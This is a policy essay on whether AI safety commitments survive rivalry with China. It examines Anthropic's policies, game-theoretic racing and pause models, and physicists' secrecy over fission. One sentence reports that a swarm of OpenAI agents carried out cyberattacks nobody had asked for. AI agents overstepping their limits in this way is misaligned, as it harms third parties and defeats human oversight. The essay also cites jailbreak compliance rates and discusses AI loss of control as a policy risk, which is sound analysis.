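# Do AI researchers' safety commitments survive when they believe a rival state is close?

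## What counts as a safety commitment, and what counts as a test of one

Scientists and companies that work on dangerous technology sometimes announce in advance what they will not build or release. Some physicists made such promises about nuclear weapons, and some biologists about germ warfare. Since about 2023, AI companies have made them about models that could help someone make a weapon or that could escape human control. People give up little by keeping these promises while nobody else is near the same result, but much more once they believe that a rival state is about to get there first. The question is whether they still keep them then. For AI researchers in the United States, the rival is almost always China.

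A recent example comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Avery Lotz (2026) of Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that on 30 November 2026 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed a delay in training its next model. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) urged the whole industry to slow down at what he called the most treacherous stretch of the journey. He also ruled out stopping, and the first reason he gave was that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The essay therefore supports a limit on the pace of development but also gives a reason not to take that limit too far. It is hard to tell from the text how much of the limit would remain if a Chinese company drew level.

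### The companies and the contest in late 2026

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general AI models. The leading American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, with Meta close behind. China has DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba, among others. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026), a commentary for Fortune, contrasts three American "frontier champions" with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers.

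Estimates of the gap between the two countries depend on who measures it. Western experts generally put the United States about six months ahead, according to a September New York Times report, *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026). Two weeks later, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily put the performance gap at about 3 percent, the lowest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). There is no agreed way to convert percentages into months. Rankings also change quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one independent index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Anthropic prefers to measure computing power, and its May 2026 paper on AI leadership said democracies had a substantial lead in it.

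It is also unclear whether China is in the race that Americans describe. That race is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people, and then superintelligence, which would far surpass them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote President Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, but they doubt that China is yet bent on racing to superintelligence. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a May 2026 article on the AI news site Transformer, points out that China's main AI plan never mentions AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. It also acknowledges that the heads of several Chinese AI companies say they want AGI, and that the March 2026 five-year plan mentions exploring paths towards it. China's intentions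 can therefore reasonably be read in more than one way, and American decision-makers have mostly acted on the alarming reading.

### Terms

A safety commitment is a limit, announced in advance, on what a researcher, company or state will build, release or allow. Without the announcement, outsiders could not tell whether the limit was kept. Personal refusals, company policies, joint pledges, laws and treaties with inspections all qualify.

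A unilateral commitment binds its maker whatever others do, while a competitor-contingent commitment applies only while rivals are behind or are observing similar limits. The second term comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's published rules linking dangerous capabilities in its models to required safeguards. Under one such clause, if Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, the company will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

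That clause could hardly use any verb but "believe", since Anthropic admits in the same appendix that it will often lack the information to know whether the clause applies. Such a promise depends on the perceived lead, which is how far ahead of the rival the decision-makers think they are. The perceived lead can be very different from the true one. Franklin Roosevelt gave the atomic bomb top priority out of a "false fear" of what Hitler was trying to do, according to an essay on the hydrogen bomb in The New York Review of Books. Perceived leads also determine the length of the slowdowns that people now propose for AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is nowhere near that long, so Lifland concludes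 that the United States probably needs an agreement with China.

Race framing means presenting a decision as part of a contest that a rival will win if one holds back. Senator Ted Cruz gave a clear example in 2025 when, announcing a Senate hearing, he said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The legal article *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes him as one of many policymakers who use the contest to argue for light rules at home. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes talk of a race from an actual race and assesses the dangers of each. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines racing itself: an actor races if the aim of reaching AGI before others mainly drives its decisions about frontier AI. By this definition, a senator who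 uses race framing isn't necessarily racing, and a company may be racing even if it never mentions China.

### When a commitment has faced a test

A safety commitment is tested only when the people bound by it believe a rival is close and have to give up something to keep it, such as money, time, influence or their lead. A company that honours a pledge while it thinks it is far ahead shows only how it behaves when it feels safe. Honouring a pledge shows even less if the pledge forbids only what the company had no wish to do.

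The condition about cost comes from an older debate over treaties. A good record of compliance may mean only that states promised things they were going to do anyway. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) made this argument in reply to a number of scholars who had noticed that states mostly obey the treaties they sign, with little enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. The paper compares states to school orchestras. A school board member finds that orchestras in two districts both make few mistakes, though one has cut rehearsals by three quarters, and she decides that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks that the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces, as states may choose treaties that are easy to keep. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom therefore judge a treaty by its depth, the extent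 to which it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

They also modeled why a promise is harder to keep the more it requires. In the model, two states start with tariffs of 100 percent and can agree to cut them. As the agreed cut grows, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating, so the threatened punishment has to grow too. The threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to sustain a cut of 5 percent, but even the threat of endless retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, and a company that makes a promise alone faces no agreed retaliation. But for companies too, a record of kept promises means little unless we know how much the promises required.

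A commitment can end up in one of five ways.

- Kept, at a price: Anthropic refused to let its models serve autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude, as Axios reported in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* in March 2026.
- Reinterpreted, so that the promise stands but asks less: in 2024 Anthropic kept its general pledge not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, while turning one threshold that had triggered stronger safeguards automatically into a "checkpoint" that prompts further evaluation.
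- Rewritten before the test came: in February 2026 Anthropic gave up promising some safeguards unilaterally, because rivals might press on while it paused, a situation that by its own account "has not yet arisen".
- Abandoned: on his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI.
- Never tested: Amodei says of the belief that AI can be built safely, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", and he has not come to believe differently.

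Rewriting a commitment is the hardest of these cases to judge. A company that changes its rules openly and early has deceived nobody, and it may have realized before its critics did that the old rule would not hold. But changing the rule early also means nobody will find out whether the old one would have held.

### Other causes that can pass for fear of a rival state

When a commitment fails, people tend to blame the most respectable cause, such as national security. The same habit long shaped the study of nuclear weapons. In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, the political scientist Scott Sagan objected that scholars had accepted almost without question that states want the bomb for military and strategic reasons. He added two rival explanations: the bomb may serve domestic interests, such as those of politicians and bureaucracies, or it may serve as a symbol of a modern state. When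 an AI commitment fails, there are three rival explanations to consider.

Commercial competition is the most common other pressure on safety commitments. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a September 2026 interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin describes the American companies as being in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Both companies were then preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the week that their chiefs called for a slowdown. These pressures would exist even without competition from China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a critic who goes further, arguing that the real race to AGI is mostly among companies based in the United States.

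Pressure from a company's own government is different from fear of a rival state, even when the government cites a foreign threat. The two are hard to separate in the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic kept its limits on military use although Washington penalized it substantially, and within hours OpenAI had announced its own deal for classified networks. The case is good evidence about whether a company will resist a powerful customer, but weaker evidence about what it would do if it thought China was about to win. Anthropic also rewrote its safety policy in February, during the same dispute, so the dates alone are not enough to tell which pressure mattered.

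The third explanation is that the maker has learned something new about the risk. A limit based on a mistaken estimate should change when the estimate does, whether that means loosening or tightening it. In 2024 Anthropic said it had softened its threshold because the capabilities in question, at the levels it had first considered, did not require the stronger safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said he wanted a slower pace because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an episode involving the AI platform Hugging Face.

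What people said at the time, the order of events, and who gained can all help distinguish these causes, but each kind of evidence has weaknesses. An Anthropic executive defended the 2026 rewriting by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark repeated in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. "Competitors" suggests commercial rivals at least as much as China. People may also make such statements to raise money. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. According to Transformer, one official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch. Private statements by people with nothing to sell deserve more weight. Transformer also reports that senior Biden administration officials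 brought every background conversation with reporters back to China.

The order of events can rule out a cause. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, argued that R1, a new model from DeepSeek, had shown that Trump was right to revoke the Biden order. But DeepSeek released R1 on the same day Trump revoked the order, so Sacks could cite the model to justify the decision afterwards, but it can hardly have caused it.

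Gain is the easiest of the three to document and the easiest to misuse. The day after attending Trump's inauguration, the head of Scale AI, which has large Pentagon contracts, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that America must win the "AI War". Investors who opposed a Californian safety bill in 2024 paid for a website warning that the bill would let China take the lead. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, describes most declarations of an arms race as political rhetoric, made to press for spending or to criticise those in office. But a person can profit from a belief and hold it sincerely, and Transformer acknowledges that some people who warn about China are true believers. Gain is a reason to examine the other evidence more closely, but it doesn't establish motive by itself.

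### A selected sample

The well-known cases are a biased sample. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who left the atomic bomb project once he learned that Germany had no bomb in prospect, is famous because he left and because he campaigned for decades afterward. A colleague who turned down the work and went on teaching would appear in few histories. Spectacular betrayals get as much attention as spectacular refusals, but a laboratory that quietly avoids a line of research makes no announcement and often leaves no document.

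Secrecy biases the sample further. According to the essay in The New York Review of Books, only the American decision on the hydrogen bomb can be studied closely, although the Soviet one mattered as much. Similarly, the published policies and frank essays on AI come mostly from a few American companies, especially Anthropic, and critics can find more broken or altered promises when a company publishes more.

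People also avoid promising what they expect to find hard, which biases the evidence in the other direction. A commitment may constrain its maker, or it may only screen for people who would have behaved that way anyway. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* examines this difficulty in treaty compliance. Nobody can say how these biases balance out, so we can't use the failure rate of famous commitments to estimate that of all commitments.

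## How belief in a close rival becomes a reason to cross a line

A researcher who cares about safety just as much as before can give up a safety commitment simply because they believe that someone less careful, or someone they would less like to see win, will otherwise build advanced AI first. A short mathematical model from 2013 shows how this belief affects people who would all prefer to be careful, and how much risk they can end up accepting.

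### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

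A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anybody's AI causes a disaster. If another team's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e, or enmity, measures how much the team minds somebody else winning. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and one is ahead by Δ. The leader chooses safety s. If the trailing team accepts defeat, the leader's AI works with probability s, which is worth (1 − e)s to the trailing team. Its alternative is to undercut the leader. To get the higher score it has to make up the gap by skimping, so its own safety must be just below s − Δ, and that is also roughly what winning is worth to it. It will therefore undercut whenever

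s − Δ > (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s > Δ/e. A leader who wants to stay ahead can afford safety of at most Δ/e, or total safety if Δ/e is 1 or more.

With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader can set safety no higher than 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster. The trailing team would drop every precaution to win, so the leader has to be fast enough to beat it even then.

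If enmity falls to 0.5, the same lead allows the leader a safety level of 0.6, and the risk of disaster falls to 40 percent. If the leader chose 0.8, the trailing team could win with safety just under 0.5, which is better for it than the 0.4 it would get from accepting defeat. At 0.6, winning and losing are both worth 0.3 to the trailing team, so it has no reason to cut safety to win. With full enmity and a lead of only 0.1, safety drops to 0.1 and the risk of disaster is 90 percent.

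Armstrong and colleagues get the same formula. In their solution the leader always wins, so the trailing team never builds anything, but its willingness to cut corners still makes the leader cut them too. They describe each team trimming its precautions slightly in response to the others until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

The paper assumes that both teams know the true gap, but the same arithmetic applies to a mistaken belief. A leader who is 0.3 ahead but thinks the lead is 0.1 will, at full enmity, run a 90 percent risk when a 70 percent risk would have been enough to win. A leader who is 0.1 ahead but thinks the lead is 0.3 will choose safety of 0.3 and lose to a rival that chooses anything below 0.2. A leader who fears losing above all else therefore has a reason to assume that the rival is close.

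### Why knowing more about rivals can raise the risk

In the model, better information usually makes disaster more likely. The table shows the chance of disaster for two teams at full enmity, calculated from the paper's formulas. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, so a higher µ means that skill matters more relative to corner-cutting.

| What the teams know | µ = 1 | µ = 2 |
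|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 33% |
| Everybody's capability | 67% | 42% |

A team that knows nothing about where the two teams stand has an even chance of winning. If it cuts safety slightly, the cut changes who wins only when the teams are almost level, but it adds risk in every case where the team would have won anyway. Such cuts usually gain a team nothing, so teams make fewer of them.

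A team that knows its rivals' capability can tell when cutting safety will help it win. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take risks with safety, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. If everyone's capability is public, the winner cuts safety whenever the runner-up is close, even when both are strong, and close finishes are common. At µ = 1, the average gap between two teams is one third, so average safety is also one third, which gives the 67 percent in the bottom row.

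However, when skill counts for little and enmity is low, it can be safer for everyone's capability to be public than for each team to know only its own. Armstrong and colleagues also admit that secrecy can undermine the trust an agreement would need. The result is therefore a reason for caution about information, but not a general case for secrecy. It is still relevant to AI in 2026, when companies can learn from public rankings within weeks how close the others are.

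Adding competitors also raises the chance of disaster when capabilities are public. At µ = 1 and full enmity, the chance is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five.

These percentages are not forecasts. The model is a single round in which teams can't negotiate, inspect, sabotage or catch up, and every team feels the same enmity towards every other. It excludes teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. It also doesn't allow a disaster to be worse than losing to a hated rival, which matters a great deal when the disaster is extinction. Precautions in the model only slow a team down, but a reader objected in *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, that developers may need some kinds of safety for their systems to work in the real world. The reader also suggested adding a government regulator.

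The model is more useful for showing that safety falls when the lead looks small and when the rival's victory looks terrible. Race framing tends to encourage both beliefs.

### "They will build it anyway"

Amodei makes this argument about companies and then about states in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". The claim about states goes beyond commercial competition, because it is an objection even to a law that bound every American company equally.

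The argument depends on the word "anyway", which assumes that the rival's effort does not depend on ours. If China would ease off when America did, or is speeding up because America is, then America's decision to race is one of the causes of the Chinese effort it is meant to answer. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on LessWrong, observes that some advocates of racing defend a race that America provokes, but that more of them say China would race regardless. Even if that is true, it is a reason to join in only if one also believes that the world would be better off with our version coming first.

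Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose 2018 paper with Cave distinguished talk of a race from an actual race, disputes the assumption in a later essay, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The article in Transformer, by one of his co-authors, gives some of the evidence. Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a serious state-led AGI project would require. China's top economic planning body compares AI to the steam engine and electricity. Zhipu AI, the company behind Z.ai, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

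Ó hÉigeartaigh also worries that the fiction could become self-fulfilling. Transformer gives an example of how that might begin. In the summer of 2025, during an AI conference in Shanghai, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opened by declaring that the United States was in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at one of the meetings there said that this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. If such people lose influence, China speeds up and the American story becomes more accurate. British contributors to a Cambridge essay collection similarly think the race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can be self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

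One remark at one meeting is little evidence that this has happened, and Rendall and colleagues say only that China may come to feel compelled to race. The objection also weakens with time. If a false claim can make itself true, then "they will build it anyway" eventually becomes correct, and even the people who helped make it correct can say it honestly.

Defenders of racing can also reply that China's position matters more than its intentions, since a Chinese company could reach the frontier for commercial reasons, whatever the state's plans say about AGI. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on the competition with China, puts the best Chinese models only several months behind and says that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. The paper does object to the word "race", because there is no finish line after which one side has conclusively won.

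Amodei is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, but he thinks there is some chance of global restraint on its use for biological weapons, because even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks. This exception is awkward for his argument, since no government wants to lose control of a superintelligence either, and Rendall and colleagues add that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of one. The obvious answer is that a government loses almost nothing by refusing to help bioterrorists, but giving up powerful AI would mean forgoing what Amodei calls incredible economic and military value, with no meaningful way to enforce the bargain on the other side. A commenter on *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a LessWrong review of Amodei's essay, asks how likely it is that evidence that would make China stop exists and Amodei has yet to obtain it. Amodei accepts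 in the essay that stronger evidence of imminent danger could justify much more drastic action, but he says he cannot see how anyone could persuade authoritarian governments to stop.

### When a selfish state would pause

The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, has said that a unilateral moratorium on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) quote this in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* as an example of the view they want to test. They accept that states act in their own interest and ask whether such a state would ever choose to pause.

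In the model, two states each choose to pause or race. Pausing is completely safe, while racing has a safety of 0.85, meaning a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, which the paper takes from expert surveys. A state that races while the other pauses improves its odds of winning. A safe win is worth 1 and, if the winner takes everything, a safe loss is worth 0. A catastrophe gives both states a payoff of −C, where C can be larger than 1. C is the main change from the 2013 model, in which losing to the rival at full enmity was exactly as bad as a catastrophe, equivalent to C = 0 in the new model.

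When two states are equally capable, uncertainty about the technology is moderate, and C = 1 (a catastrophe is as bad as a safe victory is good), each state has an expected payoff of 0.5 if both pause. If one breaks the pause, it gets about 0.48 and the other gets 0.22. If both race, each gets about 0.28. Neither state gains by breaking a pause that the other is keeping, but neither will pause alone. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Trust.

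According to the paper's formulas, that situation lasts while C is between about 0.76 and 2.16. Below that range, both states race even though they know it may end in ruin, and above it, each pauses whatever the other does. A government that thought human extinction was ten times as bad as victory was good would therefore pause on its own, out of self-interest.

A lead makes agreement harder. If one state is ahead by 0.2 and everything else is the same, the leader becomes quite willing to pause. The laggard won't pause until C passes about 1.57, roughly double the figure at parity, because racing is its best hope of winning. Roussel and colleagues call the case in which a careful leader pauses and a desperate follower races Subversion.

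Some of the model's assumptions favor a moratorium. A pause makes the eventual AI perfectly safe, and the race ends when the first superintelligence appears. The model also assumes that both states put the same value on C, and the paper acknowledges that different beliefs about it could change the result. The paper's evidence that governments increasingly fear a loss of control is dated, since it relies partly on President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump had revoked more than a year before the paper appeared.

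The critics of racing are also a small circle. Leonard Dung co-wrote this paper, the one by Rendall and colleagues, and *Against racing to AGI*. Two of his co-authors on this paper belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be built safely.

Someone who favours racing can accept all the algebra and still argue that the government in Beijing or Washington does not put C anywhere near 0.76, or that neither could tell whether the other was cheating. But this is a weaker claim than the think tank's, because it depends on what governments currently believe and can check, both of which can change.

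### "Our side is the lesser evil"

Amodei puts the Chinese Communist Party first on his list of the actors most likely to misuse AI to seize power. He argues that autocracies have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. AI would remove that limit, and he fears a repression that nobody could ever overthrow. Anthropic gives a more immediate example. Its model Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected partners in April 2026, can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. Anthropic says that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Party would have had first access to it.

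The paper also argues that Chinese companies are less careful. Only three of thirteen leading firms had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In tests by the US government's AI standards centre, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique (a way of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards), compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures are about misuse and are weak evidence of which side would be better at keeping control of a superintelligence.

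Crossing a safety line is justified only if our side's success would be better than the rival's by enough to outweigh the danger that hurrying adds. We can use the 2013 model to estimate how much danger people might accept on these grounds. In the model, safety is the chance of avoiding disaster, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e times as much as one's own. A team should therefore prefer winning with safety s₁ to letting a rival win with safety s₂ whenever s₁ is greater than (1 − e)s₂. Suppose an American thinks a Chinese success would be worth half as much as an American one (e = 0.5) and expects the Chinese AI to have a safety of 0.6. They should prefer an American AI with any safety above 0.3, and so should accept a chance of disaster of almost 70 percent.

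Real officials might reason similarly. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival. The three compare this with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Wang is the Scale AI executive who placed the "AI War" advertisement.

Rendall and colleagues think comparing the two sides leaves out most of what could go wrong. America might race and lose. The race might also start a war, since a state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a motive to strike first. They consider a preventive war doubtful for now, partly because policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, but note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba. An AI that escaped human control would be a catastrophe for everyone,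 whichever country built it. An American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home.

Amodei, who made the best-known statement of the lesser-evil argument, concedes much of that last point. He puts democracies with strong AI second on his list and also includes AI companies, which he admits is awkward to say as the head of one. He would arm democracies with AI for defence but forbid them to use it for domestic mass surveillance or mass propaganda.

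Amodei disagrees with his critics about the chance of losing control of AI. He calls it a real risk but denies that it is inevitable, or even probable, from first principles, and he thinks the odds are good if people act carefully. On that view, going slightly faster adds little danger, and who wins matters more. If the danger is large, or if haste raises it steeply, the same reasoning supports slowing down. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how large the danger is or how much haste raises it, so people who share a view of the Chinese government can still disagree about whether to race it.

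### "Only those at the front can influence safety"

Anthropic says that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to be productive when the United States has a large advantage in capabilities. It also expects the political systems that produce the most advanced AI to shape the rules for everyone. The equivalent claim for a single company is that a careful developer at the frontier can set an example and show governments what is reasonable to require.

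The influence gained excuses crossing a line only if it outweighs the pressure that one more strong competitor puts on all the others, and only if the company could not have had it from further back. Amodei's essay contains evidence on both sides. Since mid-2025 Anthropic has run filters that block help with biological weapons, which account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some of its models. Some other companies have added similar filters, but others have not. No company is required to keep them, and Amodei worries that companies will drop them to save money.

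Influence over governments has been harder to gain. California and New York have passed laws that require some openness from large AI developers, and Amodei credits the people who passed them. But he also writes that American policymakers have largely rejected the chip export controls and "judicious regulation" that Anthropic has pushed hard for. Being a leading AI developer did not persuade Anthropic's own government to grant its main requests, so it is hard to be confident that a national lead in AI would persuade Beijing to grant America's.

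The moratorium model supports the same conclusion, since a laggard in it becomes harder to bring into a pause as the gap widens. Anthropic could fairly answer that the model leaves out bargaining. A country that is far ahead can offer access to chips or models, or threaten to withhold them, and according to the paper a commanding lead is likely to bring this kind of leverage. Rendall and colleagues suggest a form of influence that requires no threats. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the devices that hinder unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, because a Soviet accident would have been a problem for America too. They think countries have the same reason to share methods for keeping AI under control. The United States had to have the technology before it could share it, but it did not have to be ahead in the number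 or power of its weapons.

### "The breach is only temporary"

Many people who favour moving fast now also say they want to move slowly later. In a 2024 essay that Rendall and colleagues quote, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that America could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to get safety right. Amodei's version is more modest. He wants to slow the autocracies for a few years by denying them chips and chipmaking machines. This would give the democracies a buffer to "spend" on building AI more carefully, while still going fast enough to "comfortably" beat their rivals. Anthropic thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible if Washington acts soon.

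The racing model supports part of this argument, because a longer lead allows more safety. Anthropic makes the same point when it warns that a neck-and-neck race would push companies on both sides to release models without prudent checks. Amodei and Anthropic want to lengthen the lead partly by holding the rival back, which doesn't require their own side to take more risks. But holding a rival back may also make it more hostile. If a chip ban doubled the lead from 0.1 to 0.2 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the level of safety the leader could maintain would stay at 0.2.

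The buffer also has to exist, and it depends on chip controls that Washington has repeatedly loosened, for example by letting Nvidia's H200 chips go to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that America is not consistently racing. Amodei himself says the controls can delay China by a few years at most, because after that it will make its own chips.

In the model, the leader knows the size of its lead and immediately uses all of it for safety. In practice, someone has to decide to do this, which is difficult because each month of delay is a visible loss, the size of the lead is a disputable estimate, and "comfortably" has no agreed meaning. Amodei also expects AI to speed up the building of better AI, which could let the leader pull further ahead. That would make a lead more useful for safety, but it would also make each month harder to give up. Rendall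 and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner's plan relied on a government that wanted to use its lead for safety. They say the Trump administration had announced that it sought global dominance in AI but had shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be properly aligned.

A defender's best answer is to name in advance the conditions for slowing down. Anthropic attempts this with its promise to delay while it believes it has a significant lead, and in his later essays on pacing, Amodei asks the whole industry to begin. Without such conditions, a temporary breach has no end date, and each model the rival releases can renew the belief that justified the breach, that the rival is close.

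## Physicists and the atomic and hydrogen bombs

Between 1939 and 1952, physicists in the United States and Western Europe twice had to decide how far to go in developing a weapon that a hostile state might build first. During the Second World War they feared Nazi Germany, which turned out to be far from building a bomb. The rival was then the Soviet Union, which tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, sooner than most American officials had expected.

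### The attempt to keep fission secret

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, worried about nuclear weapons before anyone knew how to make them. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart traced his efforts through letters and interviews. In 1935 Szilard suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that researchers share dangerous results only with nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Britain's leading physicists thought his ideas for releasing nuclear energy were unworkable, which they were at the time, and found scientific secrecy alien.

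The matter became urgent in January 1939, when physicists in New York learned that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. If each fission released enough neutrons to split more nuclei, it would start a chain reaction and possibly make a bomb possible. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to help keep the research quiet. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while he took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

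On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose team was the only one outside Columbia testing whether fission releases neutrons. He warned of bombs that would be especially dangerous "in the hands of certain governments", but he made no definite request and said only that he might send a cable if the scientists in New York agreed on a plan. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot and mentioned his own work on fission, but not secrecy. No cable came, so in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

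The Columbia group had found the same thing. It sent its papers to Physical Review on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then pressed for a delay. Fermi disliked the idea but accepted the majority view and asked the journal to wait. Once he saw the French paper, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction can sustain itself. He also expected American silence to persuade Joliot to stop publishing, because the Americans could read Joliot's results while he could not read theirs.

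At the end of March, Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré, cabled Paris with a full proposal. Physicists would still send their papers to journals to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and a group in Washington working on uranium agreed to the plan. Niels Bohr, visiting from Denmark, also agreed, though he doubted that the secret would hold.

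Joliot refused to withhold publication. According to Weart, his team was as alarmed by Hitler as Weisskopf was, but thought that nuclear power stations were a much nearer prospect than weapons. Joliot believed in open science, and he and his colleagues doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees with little standing at Columbia. If others published first, the French might struggle to raise money for nuclear power. They expected copies of unpublished papers to leak to Germany and the Soviet Union anyway, and an American news release had wrongly suggested that the Washington group had already announced their discovery. Smyth's official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, attributes the refusal to the appearance of a single letter in a journal and leaves out most of these reasons.

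The plan failed largely because scientists on the same side were competing with each other. The French could believe in the German threat and still refuse, if they doubted that other laboratories would keep quiet and cared about being first. In their next paper, in April, they estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Weart credits the paper with prompting official research programs in Britain and Germany, where three scientists wrote to government ministries about uranium. Publication therefore helped start the German effort that Szilard feared.

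A similar plan worked a year later. By then war had broken out and physicists in France, Germany and Britain had stopped publishing on fission, but those in the neutral United States had not. The US government's uranium committee did almost nothing about secrecy, and at one of its meetings in April 1940 an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Szilard had already started. He held back his own paper showing that a reactor was probably feasible, and he persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to withhold a thesis already in proof. He also proposed extra pay for young physicists who kept silent, since they were giving up a chance to build their reputations.

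The most valuable secret was that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which Anderson and Fermi found in the spring of 1940. The reactor they were planning needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the measurement, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, eventually asked Fermi to keep it secret. Later that year German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, so they relied on deuterium, a rare heavy form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. In May 1940 Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting that reactors would produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium.

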